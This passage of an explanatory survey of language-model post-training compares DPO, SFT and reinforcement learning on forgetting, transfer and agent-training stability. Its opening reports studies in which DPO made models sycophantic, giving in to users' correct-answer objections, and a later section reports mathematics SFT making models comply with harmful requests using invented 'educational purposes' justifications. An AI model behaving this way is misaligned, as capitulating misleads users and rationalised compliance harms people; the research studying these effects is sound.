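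The preference data contains almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the two answers differ only in quality. When a language model was used to judge the pairs, preferred and rejected answers were rated as agreeing with the user about equally often. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to sycophancy did not reduce it.

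Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the two teachers. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3 0.6B to only 0.6%. The derivation of DPO explains why this ratio could matter. If one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log( p_C(y)/p_R(y) ), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities the two models give to an answer. The optimum under plain DPO is then

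π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x) )^(1/β)

Training pushes the student to do more of whatever C does more often than R, and the formula does not cap the behaviour at C's own rate. Consistent with this, Olmo 3 ended up more than twice as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers from the two Qwen models lowered the student's sycophancy rate to 0.6% but also made it much worse at answering questions. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO did.

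A DPO stage does not always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell after DPO on preference pairs that a language model chose from the answers of many different models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those pairs with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate after DPO rose to 27.0%. The increase therefore comes from combining a contrastive method with a particular pair of teachers. The evidence so far covers only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test.

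Reinforcement learning probably left the rate unchanged because tests of code, mathematics and formatting do not reward a model for keeping a correct answer when a user objects, or penalise it for giving in. Olmo 3 had acquired the habit of giving in before this stage, whereas in the GPT-4o episode the reward itself probably encouraged sycophancy.

### How far each stage moves the weights

Comparing the saved models also shows how much each stage changed the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured each change as a share of the weights' overall size before that stage.

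| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 15% | 0.038% | 0.081% |
| Tülu 3 8B | not measured | 0.084% | 0.071% |

SFT moved Olmo 3's weights almost 400 times as far as DPO and almost 200 times as far as reinforcement learning. Neither of the later stages consistently moved the weights farther than the other. Some of the difference comes from the learning rate, which scales every step and was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for DPO.

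A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The DPO stage that more than doubled the Instruct model's sycophancy changed its weights by less than a thousandth. Shiromani compared the weight change from each stage with random changes of the same size, measuring the KL divergence each caused in next-token predictions on a fixed collection of web, chat, mathematics and code texts. For Olmo 3 Think, the SFT change had about 5 times the effect of a random one, the reinforcement learning change about 400 times and the DPO change about 3,300 times.

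In Shiromani's own training runs with standard losses, both DPO and SFT had less effect per unit of change the further they moved the weights. SFT had moved Olmo 3's weights a long way, so these ratios don't show that DPO is inherently hundreds of times more efficient. When each method had moved a small model's weights by about a thousandth, DPO had only two to four times the effect of SFT.

### What reinforcement learning adds after preference tuning

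To test whether DPO was worth keeping, the Olmo researchers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model from two starting points, one before DPO and one after.

| | Average of ten benchmarks | GPQA (science) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 42.7 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
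| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 60.6 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 50.2 | 62.9 | 73.2 | 82.3 |

The full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning has the highest average. Reinforcement learning adds 1.8 points without DPO and a similar 1.4 points after it, so DPO and reinforcement learning seem to contribute mostly different things. But each figure comes from a single run, and a third of the full sequence's lead over the run without DPO comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in the researchers' tests. The run without DPO scored very slightly higher on ZebraLogic and IF-Eval.

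DPO may help because it gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. After DPO, the model's answers were less varied, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to solve those problems more consistently.

However, a model that scores higher before reinforcement learning is not always a better starting point. Limiting the difference in length between the answers in the Instruct version's preference pairs lowered its mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,192-token limit on each answer in the 7-billion-parameter model's training.

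The 32-billion-parameter Think model shows more clearly where the last stage helps. Its first release had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and a later one, Olmo 3.1, had 2,300.

| | SFT | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, unfamiliar formatting constraints | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| IF-Eval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| OMEGA, mathematics | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
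| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus, programming | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning most improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions, which the reward measured directly and DPO had slightly weakened. It also improved performance on harder mathematics, and those gains were still growing when the researchers ran out of computing time. It added almost nothing on MATH and HumanEvalPlus, where the model already scored above 90, or on GPQA. Factual recall fell, and the chat score lost all of its gain from DPO.

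The fall in chat scores qualifies the claim that training did not need a KL term. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding only formatting constraints raised IF-Eval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in the other rewards, including the chat judge, prevented the drop, so a varied reward can partly substitute for a KL penalty. But it did not preserve the chat gains when the larger model was trained for longer. Whether this loss matters depends on how much one trusts AlpacaEval, since the researchers themselves dislike its bias towards a showy style.

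The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model gained far more in mathematics. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. The Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT model, but its own SFT stage trains it to answer directly, without long reasoning. Its score after SFT was therefore far below the Think model's 66.2, which left more room to improve.

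Reinforcement learning can also achieve some of this without the earlier stages. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base model directly on about 13,300 mathematics problems, and a later version of this RL-Zero model levelled off at about 50% on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 71.6% on the 2024 problems and 64.6% on the 2025 problems, though with different training data and test settings. When the researchers gave the base model random rewards instead, its scores did not improve, which suggests that the gains came from rewarding correct answers rather than from leaked test questions.

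## The same task taught by imitation and by reward: forgetting and transfer

Olmo 3's stages differed in their prompts as well as their methods, so they do not show how imitation and reinforcement learning compare on the same task. Several research groups have made that comparison by training copies of one model on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. They measured performance on the training task, forgetting (the loss of abilities the model had before) and transfer (improvement on other tasks).

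### Forgetting at equal success on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. For SFT, they paired each mathematics prompt with one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 and each chemistry prompt with one from GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and formatting instructions.

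The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, because a higher learning rate can teach the new task better but also cause more forgetting, which would make it unfair to compare one run of each method. For each level of success on the new task, they looked for the models that had kept most of their old abilities. Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The gap was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses elsewhere. On the chemistry questions, SFT had the same trade-off in a model with 14 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion.

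Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), using Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. They took their SFT answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and kept only the correct ones. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The loss is the average drop on tasks other than the one the model was trained on, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

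| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, formatting instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the puzzle instead, it was 42.0%.

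A drop to zero could mean that the model still has its other abilities but now answers every request in the puzzle's format. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs internally before and after training. On a measure where 1 means the same paragraphs remain close to one another, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, at similar success on the new task. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the answers, although this measure doesn't show which abilities are permanently lost.

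### Drift on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more training runs than is practical with language models, so they built a small task. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then continued with the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell.

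In one SFT version, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In another, it was 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answering with any digit of the right parity. The researchers examined about 500 models for each method, including checkpoints from partway through training.

Forgetting followed a single quadratic curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the digit task. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) across training methods and sets of labels. In the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71%. Measuring this divergence requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer can track it during training without a list of everything the model might forget.

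This KL divergence is KL(π_ref‖π), which Shenfeld and colleagues write as KL(π₀‖π). The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), has the two distributions in the opposite order. KL(π_ref‖π) is a natural measure of lost behaviour because it grows as the model stops giving its original answers. In the digit task, the usual order predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

Changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how the researchers measured those changes. The small weight changes from reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 are therefore weak evidence that the model forgot little. Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning preserves abilities because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to a low-precision number format, which rounds very small updates to zero. With a more precise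 format, the same training changed weights throughout the network, and the model performed equally well.

The link between KL and forgetting is looser in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. GRPO had the smallest drift and the least forgetting, as expected, but the two kinds of SFT fit the pattern less well. When they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, SFT on its own filtered answers gave a KL of 39 nats and a drop of 34.6 points. SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher KL, 48 nats, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points.

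Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3 nats after SFT on its own MMLU answers, but only 0.9 points at 35 nats after GRPO on the arithmetic puzzle. KL is a useful warning sign within one task, but models don't start to forget at a fixed number of nats. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why drift on a new task damages old abilities.

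### Many policies solve the same task

When a task has several correct answers, policies with equal scores can differ greatly in their distance from the reference model. In the four-answer example, where the reward is 1 for B, C and D and 0 for A, this is true of policies that are correct 99% of the time.

| | A | B | C | D | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
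| Correct answers in their original proportions | 0.010 | 0.594 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.010 | 0.875 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| Imitation of B | 0.010 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.06 | 2.09 |
| Imitation of D | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.970 | 2.78 | 3.23 |

Keeping the correct answers in their original proportions gives the smallest possible drift, measured in either direction. The drift from imitation depends on which answer the demonstrator chose, and is largest for D, which the reference model rarely wrote.

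Shenfeld and colleagues use the name RL's Razor for their finding that, among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning favours the one closest to the starting policy. They prove a version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. In the proof, each round of training keeps only the policy's correct answers and refits the policy to them. This filtering preserves the proportions among correct answers, so repeated rounds lead to the closest policy that is always correct.

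The proof requires each refit to be close to exact and the family of policies to have a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack. Ordinary policy-gradient steps are small and favour answers that are already common. In the table, they take B from twice as likely as C to about nine times as likely, so they end near the minimum without reaching it. Reinforcement learning still drifts less than either kind of imitation here, even without a KL penalty.

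### Changing the answers instead of the method

If forgetting depends on the distribution that a model learns, SFT should cause little forgetting when its answers come from a distribution close to the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit task, where they could calculate the best labels exactly. For each image, these "oracle" labels follow the original network's probabilities for the correct digits, rescaled to sum to one. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

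They also used SFT to train a network on the answers of another network already trained with reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher on both the digits and the clothing, within the noise of the experiment. So imitation itself does not cause the extra forgetting, at least in this small network. The researchers did not repeat either test with a language model.

In the chemistry task, they used a language model to separate two features that distinguish GRPO from SFT, its use of the policy's own answers and its use of incorrect ones. Four methods cover the possible combinations:

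| | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, behaved much like GRPO, with little forgetting and a small KL. SimPO, a relative of DPO that works without a reference model, behaved much like SFT. Training on incorrect answers made little difference to forgetting, so the use of the policy's own answers is the better explanation for the difference between the methods.

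### An explanation based on which prompts cause updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. GRPO doesn't update the model on a prompt when all the sampled answers get the same score. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer every time, even if the model has already mastered the prompt or is far from solving it. Lai and colleagues argue that these unnecessary updates interfere with what the model has already learned. *Taming the Implicit* (August 2026) treats this explanation and the use of self-generated answers as separate explanations in the literature.

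Lai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on seven tasks, one after another. By the end, its accuracy on science questions had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty lowered GRPO's final average across the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but it made training unstable, and the researchers had to restart some stages several times. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IF-Eval.

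Lai and colleagues' main comparison has some weaknesses. They used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO and ran each full sequence once. SFT also learned one of the tasks, answering questions about medical images, much better than GRPO did (62.2% against 41.3%), so the two models had not learned the new tasks equally well.

The results for simpler policy gradient methods count against their explanation. 1–0 REINFORCE still updates the model when every answer to a prompt is correct, yet it caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues also tested REINFORCE without GRPO's advantage estimates. It usually learned less than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting. The main exception was again IF-Eval, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Neither test rules out the part of the explanation that concerns prompts the model cannot solve, because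 these methods also make no update when every answer gets a reward of 0.

Chen and colleagues also sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model and used only the correct ones for SFT, a method they call Self-SFT. This excludes every prompt the model failed to solve in five attempts. It still caused severe forgetting, so avoiding prompts that are too hard is not enough to prevent it. In Lai and colleagues' own experiment, removing prompts that the model had not solved increased GRPO's average forgetting from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although this also left less training data.

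Lai and colleagues accept that training on a model's own answers helps, and see their account as a more detailed explanation of why. They describe it as supported by experiments but not proved. On present evidence, selective updates may contribute, but the source of the answers explains more of the results.

### Why stored answers are different from fresh ones

Self-SFT probably failed because its stored answers poorly represented the distribution they were sampled from. They came from the original model and were filtered for correctness, and the oracle labels that caused the least forgetting in the digit task could be sampled the same way. But the digit task has only ten possible labels, so a modest sample covers them. A language model can solve a problem in a vast number of ways, and two passes over at most five stored solutions can push it towards those particular texts.

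The drift fits this explanation. For the one-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU, Self-SFT produced a KL divergence of 39 nats, compared with 4 for GRPO. GRPO samples new answers as the policy changes, so it is less likely to concentrate on a few of them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from Self-SFT, but the model then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

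Chen and colleagues found a compromise between collecting answers once and sampling them at every step. At the start of each pass through the prompts, they had the current model write new answers, then ran SFT on the correct ones. With two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers sampled during GRPO training also worked well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

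The training answers therefore don't need to be strictly on-policy to protect the model's old abilities. Generating them in large batches is simpler and more efficient than alternating between generation and training at every step.

### Why mode-seeking training can keep old abilities

These findings seem to contradict textbook descriptions of KL divergence, which suggest that reinforcement learning (reverse KL, mode-seeking) would replace old behaviour with new, while SFT (forward KL, mass-covering) would keep both.

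Chen and colleagues resolve this with a simulation in which answers are points on a line. The target distribution has an old peak at −3, representing existing knowledge, with 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, representing the new task. They trained policies until the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured how much overlap with the old peak the policies had lost.

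The first policy could form only a single bell curve, which started near the old peak. Training with forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap, and training with reverse KL lost 0.70. Forward KL therefore caused slightly less forgetting, as the textbook account predicts. The difference is small because a single curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one under either objective.

The result changed when the policy had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL moved the smaller curve to the new peak and left the larger one almost intact. The forward KL samples all came from the new peak, so one way to make them more likely was to take probability away from the old peak. The reverse KL samples came from the policy itself. Most fell near the old peak, where the policy already fitted the target, and the rest pulled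 the smaller curve towards the new peak.

The version with two curves is closer to practice, because a language model has many kinds of behaviour and can change one without losing the others. It is still only an intuition, as Chen and colleagues say. Their target distribution includes the old peak, whereas the reward for a real task normally contains no information about unrelated abilities.

The simulation also suggests that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities mainly when the new task is close to something the model can already do. In the main version, the smaller curve started 3 units from the new peak. When that distance was 4 to 6 units, reverse KL began to damage the old peak as well. A distant task also causes the exploration problem that makes developers begin with SFT.

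### Transfer to a changed rule

Transfer is a model's ability to apply what it has learned when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with two tasks whose rules they could alter. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave compass directions such as "north" during training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

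The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised training, because reinforcement learning on the base model had failed. They then trained the resulting model further with either SFT on one expert answer per prompt or reinforcement learning with PPO, using equal amounts of computing. The table shows accuracy on the text-only versions of the tasks under the changed rules. For navigation, this is accuracy on individual steps, not whole routes.

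| | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The same pattern appeared when the model had to read images. It was trained to navigate in New York and tested on routes in cities around the world. Its score rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

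Much of the difference in the table is due to forgetting. Before the two methods diverged, the model already gave 80.8% of the relative directions correctly, and SFT almost eliminated this ability. Every expert answer used compass directions, so a model could copy them while ignoring the prompt's list of allowed directions. Reinforcement learning also rewarded only compass directions, but the model kept using the list. Reinforcement learning's own gains of 11.0 points in navigation and 3.5 points in the card game are the evidence of transfer.

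Feedback also contributed to those gains. During reinforcement learning, a program flagged the model's wrong answers, and the model could try again, up to five times in the main card experiment. SFT used single correct answers without this feedback. In a separate comparison with equal compute, reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the changed card rule by 0.5 points with one attempt and by 6.0 points with ten.

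Chu and colleagues therefore ran another version of SFT with examples that included errors and the program's messages. Accuracy under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from its data. One additional data set is not enough to support that conclusion. Later researchers tested the claim by changing the number, source and quality of the answers.

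### Giving imitation as many answers as reinforcement learning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT often match the prompts but not the answers. For example, reinforcement learning may train on eight answers to a prompt, while SFT trains on only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of reasoning tasks from other fields. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

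The first SFT runs used one correct answer per prompt, either from the stronger model Qwen3-14B or from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both kinds of SFT performed about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. Answers from the reinforcement-trained model transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B, presumably because they were closer to what the base model would write. A mixture of 70% reinforcement-trained model answers and 30% Qwen3-14B answers worked better than either source alone, but still not as well as reinforcement learning.

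The researchers then increased the number of answers to match what reinforcement learning had used.

| SFT data | Number of answers | Transfer compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per prompt | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct answers as in reinforcement learning | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers in total, including incorrect ones | About 138,000 | About equal |
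| The same total, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better |

The SFT data contained 138,000 answers, of which about 98,000 were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still helped because they contained many correct steps. They also ran a test to check that the improvement didn't come simply from more computing.

Their preferred explanation is the variety of methods in the solutions. They had another model label these methods and found 138. Larger data sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often when they solved problems from other fields. But a method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a larger data set could cover more methods without being more varied. The evidence that models used the rare methods successfully is therefore more convincing than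 the coverage counts.

Some of the measured transfer may also reflect how the models present their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2, the reinforcement-trained model 45.7 and the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so a score of 1.1 probably means the grading program often could not find a valid choice in the response. This is still a practical failure, but it is poor evidence that the model reasoned worse about the questions.

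### When imitation transfers, and what it costs

SFT can transfer well under some conditions, even when its data doesn't match reinforcement learning's. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. The solutions included Qwen3-32B's long reasoning, with backtracking and checks, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

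After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all in other areas, as in earlier studies. When training continued for eight passes, performance on programming, science and instruction following often fell at first, then rose above the starting level. The model's answers became very long during the dip and shortened as performance recovered. A researcher who stopped after one pass could easily conclude that SFT does not transfer.

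When the number of training steps was fixed, repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. On GPQA, the science benchmark, the model scored 59.9% after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches and therefore more computing, gave 63.3%. Too much training, with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, lowered scores in most areas, including mathematics.

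The type of solution made at least as much difference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B after eight passes:

| SFT data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | IF-Eval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
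| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions, which often omitted steps, lowered every score in the table. The Countdown puzzles involve almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic, yet training on reasoning about them improved scores in mathematics, programming and science. The model apparently learned to try approaches, check them and start again. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the same kind of puzzle badly damaged other abilities. The two studies used different starting models, answers and training lengths, so the training task alone does not determine whether imitation helps or harms.

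The starting model also has to be strong enough. Trained on the same data for the same number of passes, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it.

Training on the long reasoning also made three base models comply with harmful requests more often, although the data consisted only of mathematics. The increase was much smaller after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. After training with the reasoning, Qwen3-14B often generated a justification for answering, such as that the request was for educational purposes. These justifications appeared in 67% of its responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% before training.

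Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, with the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. This doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute, and SFT used solutions from a stronger model, while GRPO used solutions generated by the model being trained.

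### How reinforcement learning obtains its answers

SFT can match reinforcement learning on both forgetting and transfer when it has enough suitable answers to train on, so the claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is too broad. Much of the difference comes from which answers the model trains on and how many there are. Other researchers have begun to treat this as a data selection problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), for example, proposes filtering the SFT examples for models that take images as input.

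Reinforcement learning produces suitable answers automatically, because it keeps sampling them from the current model. With SFT, a developer has to arrange this separately, as Chen and colleagues did by generating new answers before each pass.

In Hou and colleagues' best data set, 90% of the answers came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Building such a data set for a new task would therefore still require reinforcement learning, but a developer could then store the answers and use them to train other models by ordinary SFT.

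## Agent training in 2026: reinforcement learning without a reference model

On-policy training tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty, and several developers of AI agents have dropped the penalty. An agent works through a task in turns, in which the model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. A rollout therefore contains text that the model did not write, and training leaves that text out of the loss. The reward often comes from tests that check whether the task is complete.

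### Three recipes without a KL penalty

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model with 744 billion parameters from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. After SFT, the developers used reinforcement learning to train it on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general conversation. For the reasoning stage, they removed the KL term from an existing variant of GRPO "to accelerate RL improvement". Their objective for agent tasks has no KL term either.

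*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, that Moonshot AI released in July. According to Lambert, Moonshot trained it without a KL penalty or a reference model.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried a small KL penalty but left it out of their final recipe (β = 0) because it lowered the reward overall. The recipe, TMax, trains small open models to work in a computer's command-line terminal. The researchers generated about 14,600 practice tasks and trained Qwen 3.5 9B on them for 500 steps, with 32 rollouts per task. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 16.1% to 28.8%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The penalty made the collapse less severe, but the researchers give no figures for this effect or for the loss of reward.

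Instability increased once rollouts passed 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. Many terminal tasks need more than 20 turns.

TMax also shows when a separate supervised stage is unnecessary. Qwen 3.5 9B had already had extensive post-training, and more SFT lowered its score on an easier version of the benchmark from 41.9% to 35.5%. The researchers therefore went straight to reinforcement learning. SFT raised the older Qwen 3 8B's score from 7.3% to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.7%.

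### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, the sampler, which is built for fast generation, and update the weights with another, the trainer. Even when the weights are identical, the two programs give each token slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently and do calculations in a different order.

Small differences add up over a long rollout. If the two log-probabilities differ at random by about 0.01 per token, the total difference over 100 tokens is typically about 0.1, which changes the probability of the whole text by about 10%. Over 10,000 tokens, the total is typically about 1, which changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7.

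Some differences are much larger. GLM-5's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each position. When the selection software could give different results for the same input, performance dropped drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning. Using a slower routine that always gave the same result solved the problem. In TMax, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest differences for Qwen 3.5.

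Delay widens the gap further. Some agent rollouts take much longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves processors idle. GLM-5's sampler therefore ran continuously while the trainer updated the weights, and received new weights only at intervals. A long rollout could start with one version of the model and finish with another. The developers discarded rollouts that started with a version that was too old.

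These differences matter because the policy gradient is an average over the policy's own answers, so the average is wrong if the answers come from a slightly different distribution. PPO's clipping misses the numerical part of the gap when the trainer computes both probabilities in the ratio, because the ratio then starts at 1 even if the sampler gave the token a very different probability.

Numerical mismatch is probably not the only cause of instability. Qwen 3 8B showed no large differences between the two programs in its first 100 steps, even without the higher precision, yet its training was also unstable. Microsoft (2026) suggests that tool output is another cause, because it often puts the model in a context that is unlikely under the reference model, which makes the updates noisier. This can build up over a long rollout without showing in the overall KL divergence.

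### Masking tokens that differ too much

GLM-5's reasoning stage used a remedy called IcePop. The sampler first records the probability of each token it writes. The trainer then computes the probability of the same token with the same version of the weights, and divides one by the other:

ρ = π_trainer(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_sampler(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

If ρ is between 0.5 and 2, training multiplies the token's usual update by ρ, which corrects for how often the sampler produced it. Outside that range, the token contributes nothing to the update. The usual clipping still applies to the change from the old weights to the new ones.

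TMax uses a related method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which judges the gap by the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. This difference is the total variation between the two distributions when they have only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. TMax sets the limit at 0.1. An invented example shows how the two rules differ:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
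|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| Trainer's probability | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| Ratio, ρ | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| IcePop's weight | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| Above TMax's limit? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

IcePop drops token 3, even though both programs give it a very low probability, but keeps token 2, where the programs assign 18% of the probability differently. Lambert favours measuring the divergence directly because ratios become extreme for rare tokens.

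PPO's clipping does not limit the update when a token has a negative advantage and a ratio far above 1, and the large ratio makes the update stronger. IcePop's masking removes any token whose ρ is outside the range, whatever its advantage.

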